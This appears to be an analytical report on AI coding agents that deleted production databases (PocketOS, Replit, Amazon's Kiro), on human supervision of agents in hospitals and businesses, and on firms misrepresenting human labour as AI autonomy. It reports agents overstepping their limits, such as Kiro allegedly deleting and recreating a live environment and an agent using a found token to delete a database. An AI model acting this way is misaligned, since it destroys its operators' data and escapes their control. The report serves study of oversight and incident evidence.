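Both deletions are in public collections of AI failures, which researchers and journalists use as evidence that agents are dangerous. Entries in these collections often contain less independent evidence than they appear to. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*, on PocketOS, links to three news articles, but at least two of them retell Crane's post. The editors write "reportedly" and mention that Railway helped to recover the data. However, an automatic classification on the same page lists AI as the main cause and doesn't account for the roles of the token and Railway's API.

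The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that automatically collects incidents from the news, and it asks readers not to treat the entries as its official views. Its AI-generated entry, OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, reports "significant data loss" but not the recovery. It also classifies PocketOS under real estate, although the company serves car rental firms. Similarly, the title of the AI Incident Database's Replit entry ends with "Loss of Production Data", although Lemkin restored his data. Someone counting permanent losses from these two descriptions would get two instead of zero.

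Collections of incidents also favour dramatic cases. Crane's post had a nine-second deletion and a written confession, and by the end of April it had more than 6.8 million views. In a post on Cursor's forum, *How do I stop cursor agent from deleting my database*, a user describes an agent deleting or altering a database that had no backup. That loss may well have been permanent, which would make it worse than the Replit or PocketOS loss, but a short request for help rarely becomes news. Other accounts disappear, such as one Vanlightly describes from a user who lost files to Google's Gemini CLI agent a few days after Lemkin's incident. He notes that the original post is already gone.

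The larger gap is that a collection of incidents doesn't count the sessions that went well, so it can't give a failure rate. Two deleted databases would be alarming among a thousand sessions on production systems but hardly noticeable among a hundred million. A rise in reports from one year to the next could mean that agents are getting worse, that more people use them, or that journalists have learned to look for these stories.

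A well-checked incident can still show that something is possible, and how it happens. Crane and Railway agree that an agent found a token on PocketOS's side and used it to delete a live database, and that Railway did not ask for confirmation. Because the two had opposite interests in April, their agreement is stronger evidence than repeated retellings. Railway could also help show how common such incidents are. It now holds deleted volumes for 48 hours, so it can count how often customers reverse a deletion and, where it can identify the sender, how many of those deletions came from an agent.

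## Amazon's Kiro and the explanation "user error"

In December 2025, a service at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, failed while one of its engineers was using Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Amazon attributed the failure to "user error". At PocketOS, the customer and its two vendors could blame each other, but Amazon had no outside party to blame because it had made the agent, ran the service and employed the engineer.

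### What Amazon says about Kiro's autonomy

Amazon launched Kiro in July 2025 as a code editor with a built-in agent, and added a command-line version in November. In early December it announced a separate product, the Kiro autonomous agent, as one of three "frontier agents". In its press release, *The first three frontier agents revolutionize how you build, secure, and operate* (2025), Amazon promises that such agents "work for hours or days without constant intervention". In a longer announcement, Amazon says its own developers got more from agents once they stopped "babysitting every small task". It also assures customers that they "stay in control of what gets incorporated", because the agent submits its work as proposed changes.

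In its introduction to the autonomous agent, Amazon presents supervision as a drawback of the ordinary Kiro. Amazon says a developer updating fifteen code repositories with the ordinary Kiro is "still in the loop for every single repo", whereas the autonomous agent needs only one description of the job.

The ordinary Kiro has two modes, Autopilot and Supervised. Autopilot is the default, and in it the agent edits files and runs commands "without asking for approval at each step", according to *Autopilot*, a page of Kiro's manual that Amazon updated in August 2026. Amazon recommends Supervised for critical or sensitive code. A copy of the page on a third-party site, AI Coding Tools, suggests that Autopilot was already the default in December 2025.

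Yet after the failure, an AWS spokesperson told The Stack that "by default, Kiro requests authorization before taking any action". This is wrong as a description of Autopilot. According to a second manual page, *Privacy and security*, Kiro by default applies file edits immediately but asks before it runs a command. If the same rule applied in December, the spokesperson's claim was too broad but probably true of the step that mattered, since deleting part of a cloud service usually takes a command.

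Users can waive that approval by marking commands as trusted. As of August 2026, Kiro checked only how a command began. An engineer who trusted everything starting with "aws", perhaps to list servers without being asked each time, would also have trusted the commands that delete them. The manual warns that trusting commands puts "full responsibility on you" to choose the patterns carefully.

### Two accounts of the disruption

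The Financial Times published its report on 19 February 2026, and Amazon posted a rebuttal the next day. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, four people familiar with the matter said engineers had let Kiro make changes to an AWS system in mid-December. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed.

Amazon replied that the cause was "misconfigured access controls" and that the disruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of its 39 regions. It had received no customer inquiries about the interruption. The two accounts conflict less than the tone of the rebuttal suggests:

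| | The newspaper's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Kiro | Accepts that AI tools were involved, as "a coincidence" |
| Deletion | Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment | Neither confirms nor denies it |
| Duration | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
| Extent | A customer-facing system | One service in one region, in mainland China |
| Cause | Engineers let the agent work without intervening | An engineer's access was broader than expected |
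| Second event | Another disruption, involving Amazon Q Developer | Happened elsewhere in Amazon, outside AWS |

Both sides agree that the disruption was small. A senior AWS employee who told the newspaper that the outages were "entirely foreseeable" also called them small. Corey Quinn, who advises companies on their AWS bills, disputes Amazon's framing in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (2026). He writes that Cost Explorer went down for all of AWS's mainland China operation, and that "one of 39 regions" therefore understates the outage. He gives no source, and AWS maintains that the event affected only one of its two regions there.

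Amazon acknowledges a second event but disputes which part of the company it affected. It called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", which is easy to misread as a denial that there was any second event. But it had already told the Financial Times that the event did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it took place in another part of Amazon. Amazon has published almost nothing about what happened.

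TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion. Quinn states it as fact and adds that Kiro used CloudFormation, the AWS tool that builds systems from templates, but again cites no source. The newspaper's sources are anonymous. The deletion probably happened, though, because Amazon publicly contested other details of the report but not this one, the most embarrassing.

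Amazon hasn't disclosed several facts that would help to assign blame, including which version of Kiro the engineer used, what the engineer asked for, and whether Kiro requested approval before it acted. The Financial Times reported that Amazon had written an internal review, which would presumably cover these facts. The Stack notes that Amazon publishes a full review of roughly one incident a year.

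### Inherited permissions

In AWS, a role is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on to do a job. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays the newspaper's finding that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them that person's permissions. Customers can easily end up with the same arrangement, since Kiro may use AWS credentials stored on the user's computer, as its manual warns. The agent can then delete any live service the engineer can, and the service receives the same command with the same credentials whether the engineer or the agent sends it.

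The newspaper also reported that the engineers in both events did not need a second person's approval for their changes, although AWS would normally require it. This gap is more dangerous when an agent inherits a person's permissions. Suppose the shop owner and her bookkeeper agree that neither will delete customer records without asking the other. The rule depends on both of them remembering it, because the database accepts either password. An agent that logs in with the owner's password will follow the rule only if somebody has told it to, and the deletions at Replit and PocketOS show that a written instruction gives little protection. If the database required a second person's login before any deletion, the agent would have to wait.

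The owner's approval of the agent's command wouldn't satisfy the rule either. Asking the bookkeeper is meant to involve someone who didn't start the job and isn't impatient to finish it. An owner who approves her agent's proposal may feel that two parties have agreed, even though she is the only person who has looked at it.

Permission to act is also separate from approval to act. In its manual for an agent that maintains cloud systems, Microsoft says the agent needs both before it can do anything, and recommends approval of each action on production systems. Amazon's explanation, that the role was too broad, covers only permission. It explains why the deletion was possible, but not why nobody refused the command, if Kiro asked for approval at all. Amazon has never said publicly that the engineer approved the deletion, although that approval would be its best evidence of user error.

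### "Any developer tool"

Amazon mainly argues that the same fault "could occur with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". This is true as far as it goes, since an engineer with that role or a badly written script could also have deleted the environment. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that "AI or not", nobody should have had that much access without peer review. AWS has also had worse failures that did not involve agents. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* describes a 15-hour outage in October 2025 that disrupted Alexa, Snapchat and Venmo, and which Amazon blamed on a bug in its automation software.

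But the argument is only about what could happen. The deletion required a role that allowed it and someone or something that decided to do it. A role can be too broad for years without causing harm. When an engineer deletes something by hand, the engineer makes the decision, and when a script does it, whoever wrote the script usually made the decision. If the newspaper's sources are right, Kiro made this one. A narrower role would have prevented the outage, but so would a better decision by Kiro, which Amazon's explanation leaves out.

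A fairer test would measure how often engineers with the same role and the same problem would have deleted the environment themselves. Some might have, because rebuilding a broken system from scratch is a common fix, especially on test copies. On a live service, most would probably have looked for something less drastic first. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but gave no figures.

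The October outage makes the comparison awkward for Amazon, which blamed that outage on a bug in its conventional automation. By the same standard, if an engineer asked Kiro for a small repair and it deleted the environment, the deletion was also a fault in Kiro, regardless of what the role allowed. If the engineer asked for a rebuild, "user error" is a reasonable description. Outsiders can't tell which happened without the request or the logs.

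It's also unclear whether the "user" made the error Amazon describes. AWS told The Stack that the engineer was "using a role with broader permissions than expected", which suggests that the engineer may not have known how broad those permissions were. Whoever set up the role may have made the mistake, or Amazon may have had no good process for checking roles. A vendor would attribute all of these errors to an ordinary customer, but here they are all Amazon's. The phrase "user error" mainly separates Kiro, which Amazon sells, from how Amazon's staff used it.

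Engadget reports that Amazon's leadership had also set a goal of 80% weekly use of Kiro and tracked adoption closely. Quinn accuses the company of cutting staff, mandating AI and then "blaming the humans for not supervising the AI properly". He is a polemical critic and admits that he hasn't used Kiro at scale, but an employer that sets a usage target shares responsibility for how carefully people use the tool. Replit's chief executive, by contrast, had said that the deletion by his company's agent should never have been possible.

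### What peer review implies

After the December disruption, AWS introduced staff training and "mandatory peer review for production access". A second reviewer is a standard remedy for human mistakes, so these measures are consistent with the claim that the problem was simply user error, although The Decoder finds the two hard to reconcile. Amazon says it added the safeguards because it learns from every incident, whatever the impact, which is a good policy. If critics treated every new safeguard as an admission of fault, companies would have a reason not to add any.

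By adopting the new rule, Amazon did concede a narrower point, that one engineer working with Kiro and whatever prompts it showed was not enough protection for a live system. Yet in the statement to The Decoder announcing the rule, AWS also said that "Kiro puts developers in control" because it asks for authorisation by default. Customers who rely on that default have roughly the same protection that Amazon's own engineers had before the rule.

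How much the rule helps depends on details that Amazon hasn't given. The Stack notes that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent. If a colleague approves an engineer's access for an afternoon, an agent working in that session could still delete something that neither person had in mind. Having a colleague review each destructive command would be a much stronger safeguard, but slower. Quinn objects that peer review also needs people, and that Amazon has been laying them off by the thousands.

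Making review mandatory is sensible because voluntary review is inconsistent. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-checking software. In the survey, 96% didn't trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it.

### The March outages and later changes to Kiro

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported four serious incidents on Amazon's retail website in one week (Roytburg, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), CNBC and the Financial Times both saw internal documents that named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". CNBC reported that the reference to AI disappeared before the staff meeting about the outages.

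Amazon published another rebuttal, saying that only one incident involved an AI tool, that none involved AI-written code, and that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims. In that one incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon again blamed user error, but added that "our systems allowed" the error to have a broader impact than it should have. This explanation is more complete than February's because it includes a fault in Amazon's own safeguards. Amazon's claim that the cause was "unrelated to AI" is harder to accept, since the engineer was following an AI tool's advice. But a person did decide to act on that advice, so "user error" fits better here than in the Kiro case.

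Amazon also denied reports that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers don't need a senior colleague to approve AI-assisted changes.

Amazon's marketing kept moving towards less supervision. In August, the company launched Kiro Crew. SiliconANGLE's *AWS launches Kiro Crew, an autonomous agentic orchestrator for 24/7 code development* (2026) describes it as a way to leave coding agents running unattended all day and night. Crew's developers told InfoQ (2026) that they had wanted to start a task and walk away "instead of babysitting one prompt at a time". Crew does show users each agent's plan, actions and approval steps as they happen.

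That same month, Somarouthu (2026), a developer at Kiro, described a far more cautious arrangement for live systems in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*. The team that runs Kiro's own servers uses the agent to investigate alarms. When one went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, the agent posted a diagnosis in under 14 minutes. It investigates through read-only AWS accounts, so it can reach a wrong diagnosis but can't delete the environment it is diagnosing. A person has to review any repair it drafts. The post promotes Kiro and covers only one team, so it doesn't establish how the rest of Amazon works.

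Amazon has since made Kiro's controls clearer for customers. According to Kiro's *Permissions*, by 18 November Amazon had renamed Autopilot "Accept file changes" in chats that offer a newer permission menu. The new name is much better, because the mode still prompts the user before running commands. Kiro now also checks each command in a chain separately, so an untrusted command can't run just because it's chained to a trusted one. The menu also has a new "Approve for me" mode, in which an AI model approves actions it classifies as safe, much like Claude Code's auto mode. Amazon warns that this mode doesn't replace a customer's other security controls. Customers who want the read-only access that Kiro's own team uses still have to set up the AWS role themselves.

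## Agents in hospitals and businesses

The engineers who run Kiro's servers let their agent diagnose a fault but not repair it. Many hospitals and businesses restrict agents in similar ways, even when vendors sell them as autonomous. These organizations' data is safer than Lemkin's or Crane's was, but they may pay both for an agent that works alone and for employees to check it.

### "0% autonomous"

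*The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 20 people in the United States who had worked with AI in healthcare. They were developers, people who bring AI systems into hospitals, and clinicians who use them. The interviews lasted 45 to 60 minutes each and took place between August and December 2025. The researchers asked participants how they defined an agent, how far current systems acted alone, and when they trusted or overrode one. They then labelled passages of the transcripts by theme and looked for links between the themes.

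Nearly every participant said the systems in use needed continuing human oversight. A researcher in clinical AI called them "0% autonomous" and added that "there's always a physician in the loop". Agents did best at paperwork, such as drafting notes, billing, and asking insurers to approve treatment in advance, where a mistake is less likely to hurt anyone. One participant described a more clinical assistant that helps program deep brain stimulation, a treatment that uses implanted electrodes. It cut the clinician's time per patient from fifteen minutes to five, but the clinician still reviewed the settings before they took effect.

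Participants had several reasons for this caution. Clinicians remain legally responsible for their patients, and an engineering professor said surgeons may distrust a tool because they "are on the hook". Errors that look minor, such as a missing dose in a patient's notes, can be dangerous. Agents can also be inconsistent. A professor of medicine described asking which clinical trials a patient was eligible for and getting sometimes four and sometimes none. Regulation was a further limit. One participant said that only one system based on a large language model had approval as a medical device in the European Union, and that it answered questions under a clinician's direct oversight. The chief executive of a healthcare AI start-up said society has no appropriate framework for letting "something that's sometimes wrong" operate where the stakes are high.

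The study explains why people supervise these systems, but 20 interviews can't establish how common supervision is. Most participants worked at academic medical centres, technology companies or research institutions, and only two were listed as clinical end users, a medical student and a nurse practitioner. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues acknowledge that they heard little from community and rural hospitals, patients, administrators or regulators, and observed no clinical work. Someone in a small clinic may well approve an agent's notes without reading them, and the study wouldn't have detected it.

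Aránguiz Dias and colleagues have weaker evidence about marketing. They cite pages from GE HealthCare and athenahealth to show that vendors promise autonomous clinical reasoning, but they don't analyse marketing systematically. They also write that systems operate with "decreasing autonomy in deployment", but interviews from a single five-month period can't show a decrease.

### Ten steps at most

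In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) found similar restraint in other industries, including banking, technology and retail. They surveyed 306 people who build agents and analysed the 86 responses about agents in use or in a pilot. They also interviewed the teams behind 20 such agents. The data come from April to November 2025.

| Deployed agents in the survey | Share | Number who answered |
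|---|---|---|
| Take at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 |
| Take fewer than five steps | 47% | 60 |
| Mainly serve the company's own employees | 52% | 67 |
| Have people check outputs for correctness | 74% | 31 |
| Have an AI model grade outputs | 52% | 31 |

In 16 of the 20 interview cases, the developers had set the sequence of tasks in advance. Some agents could only read data, and others had to pass automatic checks in a test environment before their changes reached the live system. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so inside a sandbox. The AI Agent Index rated enterprise platforms as high as L5 based on what customers could build with them, but these results suggest that many customers build much more limited agents.

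The percentages are less reliable than they look. Every question was optional, and only 31 people answered the one about checking, so 74% is about 23 people. Their answers cover testing during development as well as live use, so the figure doesn't show that a person checks every output. A step can be anything from reading a record to deleting a database, and the deletion at PocketOS took a single command, well within a ten-step limit.

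Pan and colleagues recruited respondents through a Berkeley conference, an online course, an industry meetup and professional networks, and the companies they interviewed were mostly in the Americas. The main analysis leaves out agents that never reached a pilot, and company policies may have kept some firms out of the interviews. The survey went to people who build agents, and they may not know how carefully other employees check the agents' work. Pan and colleagues warn against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

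*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) reports similar findings from a 2026 survey by Dynatrace, which sells software for monitoring computer systems. The survey found that people verify 69% of the decisions agents make in large enterprises, and that about half of agent projects there are still pilots or earlier trials. The 69% is close to the earlier figures but doesn't confirm them, because it counts decisions rather than agents.

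Outside healthcare, reliability seems to be the main reason for the limits. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 38% of respondents ranked technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top priority in developing agents, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. Coding agents are easier to leave unsupervised because tests can catch many of their errors quickly. There is no such test for an agent that prepares insurance paperwork, and its developers may learn of a mistake only when an insurer delays a patient's treatment. Better models will weaken this reason for checking agents' work, but surgeons will still be liable for mistakes, even if they are rarer.

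### Agentforce and "digital labor"

Salesforce, which sells software for managing sales and customer service, announced its agent platform, Agentforce, in September 2024. Salesforce (2024) promised agents that carry out plans "without requiring human intervention" and compared them to a self-driving car. It also said that the agents work within limits the customer sets and can hand work over to employees. Marc Benioff, the chief executive, set a goal of one billion agents by the end of 2025. In December 2024, Salesforce described the next version as a "digital labor platform" that gives companies a "limitless workforce". These descriptions could lead buyers to budget for agents as substitutes for staff.

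By October 2025 the emphasis had shifted toward control. Tech Brew's *How Salesforce is trying to get companies to trust agents* (2025) reported that the latest version of Salesforce's agent software included Agent Script, a language that allows "more determinism and more control". Companies can use it to decide which steps follow fixed rules and which ones the model handles. For example, a refund agent might use the model to understand a customer's message, then follow a fixed rule to verify her identity and date of purchase before it issues the refund.

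Salesforce's *A Practical Guide to Reliable AI Agents That Work* states that language models alone "aren't reliable engines for agents" and that the company's own first agents didn't always behave as intended, even with detailed instructions. It also acknowledges that a lack of trust often limits agents to simple questions and low-stakes work.

Salesforce's *The "Intern" in the Machine* describes how the company told its own customer-service agent to be helpful, and the agent started recommending competitors' software. Salesforce then prohibited it from mentioning any other company's product, which made it useless to customers who wanted to connect Salesforce to software they already owned. The company finally succeeded with a looser instruction to act in the customer's interest while remaining a Salesforce employee. Judgment worked better than a fixed rule in this case, although the article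 argues for fixed rules. It also claims more broadly that AI in business is in an "intern" phase, and that companies can relax the rules as agents prove reliable.

Some observers thought Salesforce was retreating from large language models (LLMs). In *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?*, Morgan repeats a remark, published by The Information, by Sanjana Parulekar, a senior vice president, that Salesforce had "more trust in the LLM a year ago". Madhav Thattai, chief operating officer of Salesforce AI, told Morgan that the company hadn't lost trust in the models and had said from the start that they weren't sufficient alone. In finance or healthcare, he said, "90% consistency is not okay". This position is reasonable, but the launch announcement didn't make it clear to buyers and promised "precise, factually accurate results".

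Fixed rules limit an agent's choices, but they don't provide supervision. A scripted agent can run all night without anybody checking it, which still counts as high autonomy as Feng and colleagues define it. Salesforce mainly narrowed what the model may decide, whereas the hospitals kept a person to approve the result.

Outsiders can verify very little about customers' results with Agentforce. In the launch announcement, the publisher Wiley reported resolving over 40% more cases than with its old chatbot. In December 2024, the accounting firm 1-800 Accountant said Agentforce was managing up to 90% of incoming requests, and Salesforce said it was "solving 83% of customer queries without a human" on the company's own help site. All these figures appeared in Salesforce's press releases without the underlying counts. Salesforce also didn't define "solving", so a query might count as solved when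 the customer gave up and left. Other customers described plans. Finnair "will use" Agentforce, and the appliance maker SharkNinja "will be able to" transform its customer support.

Sales figures are firmer, but they measure demand rather than how agents are supervised. TechRadar's *Salesforce AI agent platform hasn't delivered meaningful growth two years after launch* put Agentforce's recurring revenue at about $1.2 billion a year in August 2026. In a survey of Salesforce's business partners by the investment bank TD Cowen, however, only a third saw strong interest at the time, and 56% expected interest but thought customers needed more time. EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026) reported that Salesforce's agents and AI features handled 7.2 billion tasks in the latest quarter. That total combines agents with other features and doesn't show how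 many tasks an employee checked.

In September 2026, Salesforce (2026) still advertised "Agents that resolve work end-to-end" on its home page. The same month, it announced Hunter, a sales agent that can pursue a goal for weeks. Rijo (2026) reports that Hunter works out when to act alone and when to ask a salesperson for approval, but that Salesforce didn't explain how customers set that threshold. The threshold largely determines how much staff time a buyer will need to spend on the agent.

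### What checking costs

Suppose the shop owner buys an agent to answer 1,000 customer emails a month. An employee who costs $30 an hour currently spends six minutes on each, so the work costs $3,000 a month. The agent costs $1 per email, and one reply in ten is wrong. Checking a reply takes two minutes, and rewriting a wrong one takes six. Assume, generously, that the employee catches every error in the replies she checks.

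| | Staff time | Total cost | Saving | Wrong replies sent by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 100 hours | $3,000 | None | None |
| Agent, no checking | None | $1,000 | $2,000 | 100 |
| Agent, 30% checked at random | 13 hours | $1,390 | $1,610 | 70 |
| Agent, everything checked | 43 hours 20 minutes | $2,300 | $700 | None |

A vendor could accurately say that the agent would save $2,000 if it ran alone, but checking everything would use up $1,300 of that. If each check took about three and a half minutes, perhaps because the employee had to look up the order, there would be no saving.

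The $1,300 prevents 100 wrong replies, or $13 for each one. That is worth paying if a typical error is an $80 refund to the wrong customer, but not if it is a clumsy sentence. In a hospital, one wrong dose could cost far more than the agent saves in a year, so checking everything makes sense even when errors are rare.

The owner could catch more errors with the same staff time by having staff check the replies most likely to be wrong. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed have a second AI model score each output, then send the doubtful ones to experts along with a random sample of the rest.

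An agent's unaided performance is a poor guide to how much checking it needs. *READY or Not* (2026) compared two agents with nearly identical unaided scores. To reach the same 76% reliability target, the first needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the second 29.6%. For the shop's 1,000 emails, the first agent would need 96 more checks a month than the second. At 76% reliability, roughly one email in four would still get a bad answer.

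Buyers rarely get this kind of figure, because most benchmarks test an agent working alone. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues object that these tests measure abilities hospitals will never let the agent use. They argue that a 95% score on autonomous diagnosis is a poor measure of a system that will always work under a clinician. The score still has some use, because a more accurate agent leaves the clinician fewer errors to catch. But the hospital also needs to know how long each check takes and how many errors clinicians miss. One participant in the interviews thought verification was "probably a bigger bottleneck than generation".

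Checking an agent's work doesn't always cancel out the time it saves. If the five minutes for programming deep brain stimulation include the review, the clinician still saves two thirds of the time.

### Agents that people rarely check

Some deployments run with very little human review, and the clearest examples are inside the AI companies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) uses the companies' own reports to estimate that OpenAI escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents' sessions for review. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them, which is at most about one in a million of all transcripts. These figures cover monitoring for problems and presumably don't count engineers reading the code their agents have just written, so total supervision is probably higher.

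Less supervised agents exist elsewhere too. About a third of the agents in Pan and colleagues' survey ran for more than ten steps before a person intervened. If Salesforce's figure for its help site is right, most customers there got an answer that no employee had approved.

*CoworkerBench* (2026), a benchmark of office work, weakens the assumption that involving a person always improves an AI agent's work. In one study, 21 people each did eight tasks, four with an AI assistant and four without. They scored 39.1% alone and 59.6% with the assistant, excluding workdays with technical problems. In a second study with 33 people, those using the assistant still scored below the best models, both on tasks that models usually passed and on tasks they usually failed. The participants were doing the work with help, not reviewing a finished product, so the benchmark doesn't prove that reviewers make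 agents worse.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents prove reliable, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". Salesforce's comparison of an agent to an intern relies on the same idea. The approach is sensible, but if the shop's employee approves every reply without reading it, the agent will have a perfect approval record and still send 100 wrong replies a month.

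## Companies that claimed autonomy they did not have

Hospitals and businesses choose to have employees check agents' work, but some vendors supplied the people themselves and did not disclose it. This is one form of agent washing, the practice of presenting ordinary automation or hidden human work as an autonomous AI agent.

Agent washing is different from exaggerating how well a real agent performs. Suppose the shop owner buys an agent advertised as answering 90% of her customers' emails correctly, but it answers only 70% correctly. The vendor has overstated the agent's capability. If contractors abroad are writing the replies, the vendor has misrepresented what she bought, even if every reply is correct. She might never notice, but strangers are reading her customers' emails. The vendor's investors have a bigger problem, because they thought they were buying a share of software that could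 serve a million more customers at little extra cost, and the company will have to hire people instead.

*Agent Washing* (Chandrasekhar, Pedersen and Rodel, 2026), a memo from the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, uses the term more broadly, to include companies that overstate a real agent's autonomy or reliability, or that fail to disclose its risks. Such exaggeration is probably far more common, but the clearest cases so far involve products that barely worked without people.

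### Presto's drive-through orders

Presto Automation sold Presto Voice, a system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) compared the company's claims with its practice in *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc*, an order of 14 January 2025. In five filings between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto told investors that the product "eliminat[es] human order taking".

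The first version built on Presto's own technology, which restaurants began using in September 2022, needed a worker to enter every order. Software turned the customer's speech into text. A worker, typically in the Philippines or India, read the text and entered the order, and the software then spoke a confirmation to the customer. In a more advanced version that Presto began testing in June 2023, workers still entered about 70% of orders.

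Presto also reported "non-intervention" rates above 95%, but it counted only interventions by the restaurant's own staff. At a 95% rate, staff would have stepped in on 50 of 1,000 orders taken with the first version, while Presto's contractors would have entered all 1,000. The figure was somewhat useful to restaurant managers, who mainly want to know how often their staff have to take over, but it was misleading for investors because Presto still needed people for every order. The rate may also have been too high by Presto's own definition, since the company disclosed an average of 85% in December 2023.

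Presto's executives called the contractors "humans in the loop". In October 2022, one executive wrote that Presto shouldn't quote customers an automation rate "because it infers no supervision which isn't true". In January 2023, another objected that Presto wasn't telling investors that "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto corrected its filings only after it learned that the SEC was investigating.

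According to the SEC, Presto made false or misleading statements to investors around two share offerings that raised about $65 million in total. An analyst who covered the stock had assumed that intervention by any person counted against the "non-intervention" rate, and only learned from the corrected filings how much people were involved.

Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC ordered it not to break the same rules again and imposed no fine, after considering its finances and cooperation. A week before the order, Presto (2025) had announced that a group of investors had bought its assets and would run them as a private company, Presto Phoenix.

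### Nate's "non-human" assistant

Around 2020, the shopping app Nate promised roughly what browser agents like Chrome's auto browse attempt now. A user who found a pair of sneakers would tap "buy", and Nate would choose the size, fill in the address and complete the purchase. The founder, Albert Saniger, told one investor in a pitch deck that Nate was "the first non-human executive assistant" and could buy things online "without human intervention".

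In April 2025, the SEC sued Saniger for fraud, and federal prosecutors in New York filed criminal charges against him. He has pleaded not guilty, so the claims that follow are allegations.

According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), contract workers, mostly in the Philippines, completed nearly all of Nate's orders by hand in early 2020. In June 2021 an employee told Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero". That autumn Nate began using bots, simple programs that could buy only from websites they had been trained on. Saniger knew their limits, because he had warned in his own pitch deck that bots crash whenever a merchant adds a new product. If this account is correct, Nate fits both parts of the definition of agent washing, because it first used hidden workers and later used ordinary automation.

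The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that Saniger also hid the automation rate from most employees by restricting access to the dashboard that showed it and calling the data a trade secret. The SEC adds that he kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses, so that workers could promptly complete any order those people placed.

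One investor's employee made a successful test purchase before the investment but could not tell from it whether a person or software had placed the order. An unannounced order would not have helped much either if it came from an address on the list.

The same employee asked Saniger how often the app failed "today in terms of when a human needs to get involved". Saniger answered that success ranged from 93% to 97%, looking at "the automation piece only" and assuming a user base that represented the entire world. At the time, people were processing nearly every order. His lawyers may argue that these qualifications made his answer an estimate of what the technology could do, although the employee had asked about its current performance.

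Saniger raised more than $42 million, and the SEC says investors lost almost all of it. He also sold $3 million of his own shares. In June 2022, The Information, a technology news site, questioned Nate's use of AI. Nate then failed to raise more money and closed in January 2023.

The criminal and civil cases were both at an early stage in June 2026, when the law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed them in *The First Real Test* (2026). Lawyers had until September to file pretrial motions in the criminal case, and the court had set a conference for 5 November. Quinn Emanuel calls this the first case about AI disclosures to head towards trial instead of a settlement. Companies that settle with the SEC usually neither admit nor deny its findings, so no jury has heard arguments about how far the rules on AI claims extend.

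### Air AI's "zero management"

Air AI sold small businesses and entrepreneurs a package of coaching and software for between $15,000 and $30,000. The main attraction was a conversational AI that would make sales calls. In August 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer-protection law, sued the company and its owners. The complaint quotes Air AI as promising that the software could do "the entire job of a full time agent", meaning a human sales agent, and that it "requires zero management" (FTC, 2025).

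The FTC alleges that some buyers never got the software, and that for others it often couldn't place a call, schedule an appointment or take down an email address. To make it work at all, customers had to write answers in advance to every question a caller might ask. One customer spent months preparing the software to answer questions about a building company's floor plans. It read out parts of the script it wasn't supposed to say, hung up on people moments after they answered, and invented answers to questions he hadn't covered. He decided he couldn't show it to the building company.

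Air AI fits the definition of agent washing less well than Nate does, because the FTC doesn't allege that people secretly made the calls. The hidden labor was the customer's, since a business owner who expected the software to replace a salesperson had to manage it more closely than she would probably have managed the salesperson.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025), which had suggested earlier that month that the FTC might pursue claims about AI agents, noted the allegations about autonomy and replacing employees. The case also concerns promised earnings and refunds that customers rarely got.

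In March 2026, the FTC announced a proposed settlement that would ban Air AI and its operators from selling business opportunities and from misrepresenting any product they sell. It includes an $18 million judgment, but they would pay only $50,000 because they can't afford the full amount. A judge has to approve the order, and the FTC still listed the case as pending in May.

### What the law asks of a claim

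Securities law prohibits misleading statements to investors if they are material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider them important in deciding whether to invest. An omission can also be illegal if it makes what was said misleading, as when Presto called speech technology "our technology" without saying that it was another company's.

The SEC found that Presto broke a rule that requires only negligence, so it didn't need to show that anyone meant to deceive. In its case against Saniger, it also alleges fraud under a stricter rule, which requires it to prove that he knew his statements were false or was reckless about whether they were true. Each criminal charge against him carries up to 20 years in prison.

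Advertising law applies a similar test to claims made to customers rather than investors, and it also requires a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. A vendor that advertises a guess that its agent will save ten hours a week breaks this rule even if the guess turns out to be right. The FTC applied this requirement to automation in its 2024 case against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer". The proposed order prohibited the company from claiming, without evidence, that it could substitute for a professional service.

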